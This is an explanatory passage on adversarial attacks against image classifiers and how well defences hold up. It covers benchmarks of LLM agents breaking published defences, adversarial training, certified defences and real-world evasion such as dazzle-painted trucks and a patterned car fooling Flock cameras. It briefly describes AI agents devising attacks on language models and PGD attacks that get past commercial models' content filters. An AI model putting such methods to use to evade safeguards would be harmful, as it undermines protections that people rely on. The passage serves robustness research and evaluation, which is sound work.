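Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving published image defences to agents built on large language models. The first version of the benchmark (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has 51 implementations of defences from research papers. Another 24 come from a Google self-study course, whose developers rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse.

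An agent can receive the defence's code, the paper describing it, and 1,000 pictures. It has to return altered pictures that stay within a fixed limit, and it breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half its normal level. A program can check this, so nobody has to judge the agent's argument.

| Agent | Exercise defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
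| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Testing only on the tidy exercise code would have missed most of this difference.

The first version of the benchmark also recorded where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the early agents on research code, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form. It failed on the other 20 before it could test their robustness, often because their code altered pictures in complicated ways. It made 22 of the 31 differentiable, so that it could compute a gradient through them, and got FGSM to work on 13 and PGD on 11. No early agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. When a defence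 masked its gradient, agents could follow the useless gradient but never worked out how to repair it.

The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Researchers had already published attacks that broke some of the defences, so a success in the benchmark isn't always a new discovery. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely helped. The benchmark's developers also caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings.

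These results are old for this field. The benchmark's public log page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest in the published paper is Opus 4. Many of the early failures were ordinary programming problems, which AI agents now handle far better, so current agents could probably do much better than 37%. The closest recent evidence concerns attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. Expert labour used to limit how many defences anyone could test, but that limit is becoming less important for both attackers and evaluators.

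### What secrecy can add

The web-shop result can also count in favour of secrecy, since accuracy was about 40% as long as the attacker didn't know about the JPEG step. Researchers have studied attackers who lack full access less than those who have it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against adaptive attackers without the weights, to see whether a defence that fails under full knowledge might still help against a weaker opponent. Such a defence might help, but the owner has to know how long the secret will last and what an attacker can do without it.

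Rate limits make some attacks impractical. If a service allows each customer 1,000 queries a day, measuring one full gradient pixel by pixel for a 224-by-224 photograph would take about five months. But the Square Attack needs so few queries that the same customer could attack five photographs a day if the classifier is undefended. An attacker can also open more accounts, and a rate limit does nothing against an attack computed entirely on a surrogate. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 22% to 100% across six commercial models with secret weights, using ordinary PGD and public encoders to make a model misidentify a person or to get past its content filter.

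Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence gains nothing by making each attack take ten seconds of computing instead of one. That objection doesn't apply to limits on how often users can query the model, because an attacker can buy more computing power but can't make the owner's server answer more queries than the limit allows.

A secret key is a hidden setting that changes how the classifier processes pictures. It differs from the fresh random numbers in the defences above, whose distribution an attacker can learn and average over. One defence in the 2018 survey replaced small patches of a picture with patches from clean photographs. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it did this. A key helps only if there are many possible settings and an attack that works on one seldom works on the others. Otherwise the attacker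 can average over possible keys, as with random resizings.

Frequently replacing the model has a similar weakness, because a retrained network shares many of the old one's faults. Judging by the results of Crawford and colleagues described earlier, replacing it every month would probably help against the faintest changes, but much less against changes of the usual size and even less against a printed sticker. The owner would also gain little without training the new model on different data or in a different way.

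All of this assumes the attacker can't obtain the current model. Secrecy is therefore more useful for a classifier on a well-guarded server than for one inside a phone app or a roadside camera.

### The case for letting outsiders in

The strongest argument for openness is the record of broken defences. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, most of which had passed adaptive tests by their own developers. All thirteen teams had published their code or supplied it on request, and the outside researchers used it to find the failures. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply. Because Zhang and colleagues shared their attack code, Fort could also correct their exaggerated result, which might otherwise have stood.

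*Claudini* makes the usual argument for publishing attacks, that the weaknesses exist anyway and keeping them secret mainly helps people who would find them on their own. This is easier to accept for a research prototype than for a classifier in use. If a city publishes the weights of its camera software, attackers can start work the same day, while the owner may need months to replace the model and can never take the old weights back.

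An owner can keep the weights, code and defences from the public and still let outside testers examine them under a confidentiality agreement. The testers then learn how well the classifier would resist attacks if the secret got out. But the public has to trust the testers, and a small group may miss an attack that a larger community would find.

Some tests need access to the training data as well as the weights. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant mislabelled pictures, called canaries, in the training data and later check how easily an attack can undo what the model learned from them.

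1. Train a reference model on the normal data. For each training picture, find the wrong label with the highest score and measure the right label's lead over it, $m(x)$.
2. Estimate how small an attacker could make that lead within the budget: $m(x) - \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$. The second term is the linear arithmetic from the second section, with real slopes in place of fixed weights.
3. Take the pictures with the lowest estimates, usually 1% of the training data, and give them the runner-up label.
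4. Train the defended model on the full set, including the canaries.
5. For each canary that the model now gives the false label, use PGD to look for a small change that restores the original one.

Jung and Szyller applied this to CIFAR-10 networks trained with three forms of adversarial training. The table shows the results with 1% canaries and a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Robust accuracy on normal test pictures | Attack success on normal pictures | Canaries restored to their original label |
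|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The methods score almost equally well on the standard measure but differ widely on the canaries, which the researchers take as a sign that average accuracy hides weak spots. They also audited two certified defences, which mathematically guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The guarantees held for every canary but were much weaker. For one defence, the average guaranteed distance fell from 0.449 on normal pictures to 0.061 on canaries.

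The gap between 36.8% and 91.1% overstates the danger to normal pictures. Restoring a canary means overcoming a false label the model learned from a single picture and pushing it back to the correct answer, whereas a real attack has to push it away from the correct answer. With TRADES, the audit still restored 52% to 54% of randomly chosen canaries, so roughly half of that method's gap between canaries and normal pictures seems to come from the mislabelling itself. The audit is more useful for comparing training methods than for estimating how often an attacker would succeed. It also requires the training data and a fresh training run, so an outsider can't do it without the owner's help.

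## Which defences hold when the attacker knows everything?

Most of the defences in the previous section left the classifier's errors in place and only made them harder to find. Adversarial training removes some of the errors, and it has held up against years of attacks by people with full access to the weights. But it takes a lot of computation, it lowers accuracy on normal pictures, and the best network on the standard test still misclassifies more than a quarter of small photographs under attack. Certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, but that size is small.

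### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues set the pattern in 2017. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss low on the training pictures. They instead looked for weights that make it low on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big]$$

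The attacker's problem is the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer's is the minimum outside them. Nobody can find the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a version for CIFAR-10 in which each training step works like this:

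1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD, each of 2/255, keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original.
3. Hold the altered pictures fixed and calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a short step against that gradient.

The program then computes fresh adversarial examples for the next batch, because the network has changed. This version uses a loss called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture to a penalty for output that differs on the altered one. Developers can give the penalty more weight to make the network more robust, but this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

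Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a TRADES training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary training step. A rough count gives nearly the same figure. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, the backward pass takes about two more, one for the gradients at each layer's inputs and one for those at the weights, so an ordinary step takes three. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes two units, and ten attack steps take 20. TRADES then trains on both the original and the attacked image, which takes another six. The total is 26 units, or 8.7 times the compute of an ordinary step.

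Developers can avoid most of this computation by training on one-step FGSM examples, but the network sometimes learns to resist only that attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on plain FGSM examples with a budget of 12/255 classified 80.23% of normal pictures correctly, but 0.00% under a stronger attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs until the researchers added a safeguard. With the safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided collapse, and their robust accuracy averaged 50.45%. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it required several times as much computation.

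### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on normal pictures, because some of the fragile features it learns to ignore are useful there. Tsipras and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2018, and an invented example along similar lines shows how it arises. Suppose each picture has one strong cue, worth +1 or −1, that points to the right label 90% of the time. It also has 3,072 faint cues, each shifted towards the right label by 0.05 amid random noise of size 1. A classifier that adds up the faint cues is right 99.7% of the time. If an attacker can change every cue by 0.1, the faint cues shift towards the wrong label instead, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

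*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 defended models on normal pictures with that of undefended models of the same or a similar design. The defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because Bunzel found an exact match for all 30 networks there, whereas many of the CIFAR comparisons use a related design.

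Bunzel also compares the defended models with the best undefended model of any design, which widens the gap to 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet. That comparison is useful to a buyer choosing between products, but it is less useful for judging adversarial training, since many of the defended networks are older or smaller designs that would have scored below the best model anyway.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

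A measured robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to test it. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for an evaluator to tune. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest boundary between labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's scores, so it can still work when a defence has masked the gradients.

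One of the APGD losses is designed to work even when a defence scales up the logits, the trick described in the previous section. It subtracts the largest other logit from the correct label's logit, then divides the result by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation in effect does, leaves this ratio unchanged.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic defences and found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case, with drops of more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. AutoAttack is also stronger than a long run of PGD. On eleven defended ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), it left accuracy 2.3 to 6.0 points lower than 100 PGD steps did.

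RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended models. Its maintainers test each one with AutoAttack and also accept results from adaptive attacks. The CIFAR-10 list ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, the "best known" robust accuracy. RobustBench leaves out randomised defences unless they come with a proof, because a fixed set of attacks can't test them reliably. The table shows some CIFAR-10 entries from April 2026, for a budget of 8/255.

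| Network | Year | Right with no attack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Trained with extra unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network, also with extra photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Trained with 50 million generated pictures | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million generated pictures | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

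Stronger attacks have barely lowered the 2017 result in almost a decade. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for this kind of training in 2018, and AutoAttack gives 44%. Few other defences from that period have kept so much of their reported accuracy.

MeanSparse raised the accuracy of three networks under AutoAttack, but only because AutoAttack has difficulty with it. It is added to a trained network and suppresses small deviations of each feature from its average. With MeanSparse, the 2024 network's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, above the networks in the table, and Bunzel lists the result as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. But an attacker who used BPDA to get a gradient past MeanSparse reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. Another CIFAR-10 network went from 71.07% to 72.08% with MeanSparse, then fell to 68.94% under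 the adaptive attack. On CIFAR-100, according to RobustBench, the corresponding figures were 42.66%, 44.78% and 42.25%.

This affects the ImageNet ranking, where the budget is 4/255. The top entry in Bunzel's data is a MeanSparse network that classifies 78.80% of normal pictures correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack, but the data includes no adaptive result for it. The best figure before MeanSparse was 59.56%, which may be safer to rely on. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) gives the highest reported ImageNet result, which is not on the leaderboard: 71.0% under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion weights trained on a billion pictures.

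AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of other defences by more. One network with a differential-equation layer kept 71.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples computed on a related model reduced that to 64.20%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites a 2025 finding that even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. Liu and colleagues found that adding their newer SDM attack to AutoAttack made it slightly stronger. The listed accuracies are therefore upper limits, but they have held up well for plain adversarial training.

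### How far can scale go?

The rise from 44% to 74% came largely from bigger networks and more training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where that road ends. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For pictures as good as real ones, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

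where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. As $N$ and $D$ grow, their terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches $E$. The researchers converted that remaining loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula was good enough to guide training. According to it, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same computing budget, then beat it by about one point.

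Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is several hundred million times more than their own best network, which took somewhat more than $10^{21}$. Such a long extrapolation could be badly wrong, and a better training method would change it. The estimate has held up so far as a forecast for existing methods, since their 2024 network still had the highest best-known accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026.

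To find out why the curve might stop at 90%, three of the researchers tried to label the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. If they had labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. GPT-4, a language model that can read pictures, would have scored 85.31%.

The team judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer showed their original label clearly enough to be a fair test. For 39% of these, most viewers and the network gave the same wrong label, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. Gaziv and colleagues also found, with larger photographs, that attacks on robust networks often change what people see. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

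The predicted ceiling and the human score measure different things, so their close match is only suggestive. The attack people faced was computed against the network, because AutoAttack can't be run on a person. People also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, which are only 32 pixels square, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The evidence is firmer that 8/255 is a large budget for such small pictures, and that some of the remaining "failures" on the leaderboard are pictures whose label has become debatable.

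### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence gives assurance against attacks that nobody has tried, up to the size of change its proof covers, whereas adversarial training does not. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established for the L2 norm in 2019, is the certified defence that scales best to large networks.

The owner takes an ordinary classifier $f$, preferably one trained on noisy pictures, and never uses its answer directly. Instead, a program adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

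$$g(x) = \text{the label that } f(x + \eta) \text{ gives most often}, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$, no change with an L2 length below

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16.

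The proof finds the arrangement of errors that would let an attacker change the winning label with the shortest move. If 99% of the noisy copies get the winning label, the other 1% fall in regions where $f$ gives a different label. In the worst case, all those regions lie beyond one flat boundary. For exactly 1% of the noise to cross it, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from the picture. The attacker would have to move the picture all the way to the boundary before half the copies crossed it, and every other arrangement of errors requires at least as long a move.

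The proof holds even if the attacker has the weights and knows $\sigma$. Averaging over the noise defeated the randomised defences of the previous section, but it doesn't help the attacker here because the guarantee is already about the average.

The radius is small, though. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph, shifts each value by about 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual limit in tests, gives a length of 12.2, more than ten times as much. Even turning one black pixel white falls outside the guarantee, because changing its three values from 0 to 1 gives a length of 1.73.

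More noise would enlarge the radius, but noise of size 0.5 already shifts a typical pixel value by about 128 levels, and the classifier still has to recognise the picture underneath. A higher $p$ helps only slowly, because the program has to estimate $p$ from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, an owner who wants 99.9% confidence in each certificate can claim a $p$ of about 0.993 and a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to 1.91, and the certificate takes 100 times as many passes through the network.

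A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If $g$ confidently labels a dog "cat", the proof guarantees only that small changes to the picture won't change that label. Each guarantee applies to one picture, so evaluators report the share of test pictures that are both correctly labelled and certified at a given radius. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the L2 radius, such as a rotation or a large sticker.

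### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Other certificates need no random noise. A training program can calculate limits on each unit's output for any change within the budget, and adjust the weights until the right label wins even in the worst case. RobustBench lists one such network from 2020, tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Its developers proved that 32.24% of the test pictures were safe, and the network classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, only 0.4 points more. But it got only 44.73% of normal pictures right. The 2024 adversarially trained network scores 49 points higher on normal pictures and about 41 points higher under known attacks.

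Another approach limits how much the network can magnify a change. A network $\phi$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le L \, \|x' - x\|$$

for every pair of pictures. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, published in November 2026, combines such a network with a classifier that compares its output with stored examples, called prototypes, and picks the label of the nearest one. The comparison gives a margin that is easy to calculate. Suppose the output lies at a distance of 2 from the right prototype and 5 from the nearest wrong one. Moving the output by less than 1.5 leaves the right prototype less than 3.5 away and the wrong one more than 3.5 away, so the answer can't change. If the network magnifies changes at most three times, the attacker must change the picture itself by at least 1.5/3, or 0.5.

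The smallest valid $L$ is intractable to compute in general, even for two-layer networks. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid value, but it is often too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that each magnify changes by at most a factor of two give a limit of 1,024. Forcing $L$ too low doesn't help either, because a network that ignores its input is perfectly stable and has an $L$ of zero.

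The 2026 paper's method adds random noise to pictures during training and penalises the network whenever its output changes too much, rather than imposing a strict limit. This takes much less computation than adversarial training. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.20, the combined classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD, while the versions without the constraint got almost everything wrong. But random samples can miss the directions an attacker would choose, as the random-noise tests of 2013 showed, so the researchers call this robustness empirical, not certified.

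Prototype classifiers can also have certificates that are fast to calculate. The same paper cites a 2020 result in which certifying a whole test set took about as long as randomised smoothing needed for one CIFAR-10 picture. It also cites Voráček and Hein (2022), who replaced the usual norms with LPIPS, a distance designed to reflect how different two pictures look to people. Under that measure, their classifier got 80.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures right and was provably robust on 40.5%, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood attacks on 9.8%.

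Any certificate depends on the software that calculates it. Talluri reports that a 2025 benchmark called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Certificates against patches

An attacker can change the pixels under a sticker by any amount, so an L2 or L∞ certificate is of little use against it. But a defence can exploit the fact that a sticker covers only part of the picture. For example, a method Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020 classifies many narrow strips of the picture separately and chooses the class predicted most often.

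A classifier can vote separately on 224 overlapping vertical strips of a picture 224 pixels wide. Each strip is 20 pixels wide, and one starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge. A square patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 20 − 1, or 51, of them. At worst, each of those strips switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two, so the patch can't overturn a lead of more than 102 votes. If the vote is 170 to 50, the worst patch would leave it at 119 to 101.

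The certificate holds even if the attacker knows all the weights, chooses any pattern and puts the patch anywhere. But each strip contains only 9% of the picture, which makes it hard to classify, and the certificate covers only one patch of the stated size. In an uncropped picture, a sticker that is 32 pixels wide when a car is 20 metres away is about 64 pixels wide at 10 metres. It then touches up to 83 strips, so the same vote of 170 to 50 no longer guarantees the answer.

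### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. Some developers use one as a filter, a defence called diffusion purification. They add noise to the incoming picture to mask the attacker's change, let the diffusion model remove the noise, and classify the result. The defence is attractive because the owner can keep the existing classifier and doesn't have to choose a budget or norm during training.

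Adding noise does not reliably drown out an attacker's change. As the second section's arithmetic showed, a calculated change can have hundreds of times the effect of random noise of the same size, so it can matter even when the noise is much larger. Whether purification stops such changes has to be tested, and researchers disagree about how.

An attacker who knows everything has to calculate gradients through the whole cleaning process, which may run a large network dozens of times, and average them over the random draws. Many developers now follow a protocol that Lee and Kim proposed in 2023. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) lists the protocol's CIFAR-10 settings as 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws at each, or 4,000 gradients per picture. If cleaning takes 100 passes through the diffusion model, the attack needs 400,000 forward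 passes and as many backward passes.

Under this protocol, evaluators use PGD with averaging on purification defences and AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) explains that these networks are trained against PGD, so testing them with it would overstate their robustness. The reasoning is sound, but a table comparing the two kinds of defence then compares results from different attacks, and a purifier may score higher because its attack was weaker.

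Earlier tests seem to have overstated the robustness of diffusion purification. Talluri summarises work by Kassis and colleagues (2025), who found that these tests had calculated the gradients through diffusion models incorrectly and used too few random draws. When they corrected both faults, the defence's robustness collapsed. *DiffHammer* (2024), an independent study, reached a similar conclusion.

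An altered picture may fool the system on some draws and not others, so the number of draws matters. If a picture succeeds on one draw in five, a single-draw test will count the system as robust to it 80% of the time, though an attacker can keep submitting it until it works. A majority vote over many draws would stop that picture, so the attacker has to find one that succeeds on more than half the draws, which Kassis and colleagues also managed. A purifier's published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless its developers tested it with exact gradients and many draws.

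### Changes the defence was not built for

Even the best-tested defences are robust only to the kind and size of change they were trained for. Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had learned from adversarial examples at 8/255, and varied the budget. Their success rates imply the following accuracies:

| Attacker's L∞ budget | Accuracy under SDM |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 66.8% |
| 8/255 | 41.2% |
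| 12/255 | 19.8% |
| 16/255 | 7.4% |
| 20/255 | 2.1% |

Doubling the budget removed most of the protection, and changing the norm can have a similar effect. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 127 levels, about sixteen times the limit an L∞ defence at 8/255 is designed for. Scale helps somewhat. Wang's billion-weight network, trained only on L∞ changes, beat the previous best networks trained that way by about 14 points on L2 attacks and 13 on L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes.

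MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of change at 20 strengths each, or 180 combinations. Besides the three norms, attackers may warp the picture, recolour it, move pixels sideways, alter the numbers in a compressed JPEG file, or make changes limited by the LPIPS distance. According to Talluri, the benchmark's developers tested 16 defended models and found that accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing. The strongest settings contribute to that result, since any model fails if the attacker may change enough. But average scores had improved from model to model while worst-case accuracy stayed below that level, so a model with a good average can still have almost no defence against one kind of change.

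Developers can train a network against several kinds of change by running an attack of each kind on every picture and using the result the network handles worst. Running three ten-step attacks takes three times as much computation as running one, and the network is still not trained against a fourth kind of change.

Someone who wants to fool a camera isn't limited to the list. The licence-plate rim described earlier leaves the plate itself unchanged but alters its surroundings by far more than 8 levels. The 73.71% on RobustBench doesn't measure how such a rim would perform against a plate reader. The reader's owner would have to print one and test it, and would still need other safeguards, such as human checks or a second sensor, against patterns that nobody has tried.

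## Have people used this against systems in service?

People have tried to fool working systems with printed patterns, paint and old tyres. Most of the published cases are demonstrations, informed guesses about military equipment, or evasions that needed no calculation. None of the cases below is a confirmed attack by someone who used the target model's weights.

### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

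In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes began to spread online. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, one of roughly straight lines and one of leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels. They resemble dazzle, the geometric camouflage that the Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's course and range harder for submarine crews to judge.

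At the time, Ukraine was sending drones against supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One model, the American-made Hornet, costs about $6,000. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, an operator reportedly picks an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack by itself. Newdick thinks the paint is meant mainly to stop the software from flagging the truck.

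Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that stripes would affect a detector whose training data didn't include them. Developers also keep military detectors narrow on purpose so that, in De Cubber's example, a detector trained on military buses doesn't label school buses as military. This strictness makes a detector more likely to miss a military truck with strange paint.

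Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the paint may work better than many people realise, because it makes the trucks "out of distribution", or unlike the pictures the classifier learned from. But he expected any one paint job to work only briefly, because the drones' developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians would then change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a page from Humphreys's own Radionavigation Laboratory, says that experts "confirm" the effect, but it rests on the same interview and reports no test.

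Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on Ukrainian military television on 3 June: "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures and had an obvious reason to sound confident. His statement is also compatible with what De Cubber and Humphreys said, because a person watching the drone's video can recognise a striped truck even if the software can't. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. It added that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but wouldn't discuss specifics.

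*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes an expert who said that the paint's effect depends on the quality of the drone's sensors and algorithms, whether the drone also has a thermal camera, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat. Ordinary paint may do little against an infrared camera, especially at longer wavelengths.

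No one has reported that the painters had a copy of any drone's model. They could have recovered one from a wrecked drone, but Newdick calls the paint an "extemporized response", and nobody has offered evidence that the painters calculated the pattern. Nobody has published a count of the striped and plain trucks that drones passed over or hit.

Around August 2023, Russian crews began laying old tyres on the wings of bombers and strike aircraft, and a satellite photographed them on a Tu-95MS at the Engels-2 air base on 28 August. The crews were probably trying to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that find their targets by comparing the camera's view with stored images. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings.

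Newdick thinks this remark confirms the tyres' purpose. The remark is good evidence that the tyres can confuse some models, but Moore didn't mention any weapon that had missed a bomber because of them. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on bare concrete at its bases, which might draw a missile to an empty spot.

### Why unfamiliar paint is weaker than a calculated pattern

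The stripes and tyres make an object look unlike the training pictures. An attacker with a model can instead choose each part of a pattern to lower that model's score. In the second section's linear example, a calculated change had about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Stripes could matter much more than random noise, because they change whole blocks of neighbouring pixels together and cover the green paint that the detector may rely on. But without a model, the painters can't design the stripes to lower the detector's score or measure their effect before the truck leaves, so they have to judge the paint by which trucks come back.

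Because the stripes are visible, developers can photograph painted trucks or add stripes to their existing pictures by computer, then retrain the classifier. The paint may then make the truck easier to find, since a drone could learn to look for the pattern and nothing else on the battlefield looks like it.

Retraining is less effective against a calculated pattern, because an attacker who obtains the new weights can calculate another one and test it on a computer before printing anything. Paint has one advantage in that it isn't tied to a particular model, so the same stripes might work against several kinds of drone. Newdick also points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to train a detector against an endless supply of new patterns.

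### The patterned car at Def Con

For about a year, Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, generated patterns by computer and tested them on object detectors in his noRecognition project. The project began with attacks on single open-source detectors and grew into a reinforcement learning system, which proposes a pattern, checks whether the detector still recognises the object, and adjusts its next attempt. Swearingen counted 31.7 million tests, or about one per second.

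The project had its first public test on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes car videos, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

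Some of the first reports overstated the evidence. On 17 August, Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but "its detection software logged nothing". Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) was more careful, noting that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

The video came out around the start of September and made the result look more modest. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera doesn't save a photograph if its confidence is below 75%, so the wrap had to push the score below that. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger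 only after the team covered the windows as well.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the pattern. Windows are a strong sign that something is a car, so covering them with any opaque material might lower the score. Carscoops mentions no test with the same areas covered in plain vinyl, which would help separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding the windows. A car with covered side windows is also dangerous to drive and, according to the article, easy for a person to spot.

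The reports also differ on whether a single pattern beat all 11 open-source detectors. Cluley describes one that did, while TechSpot refers to more than one pattern. According to Swearingen's own account in Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen had beaten every model tested, one at a time, but was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once.

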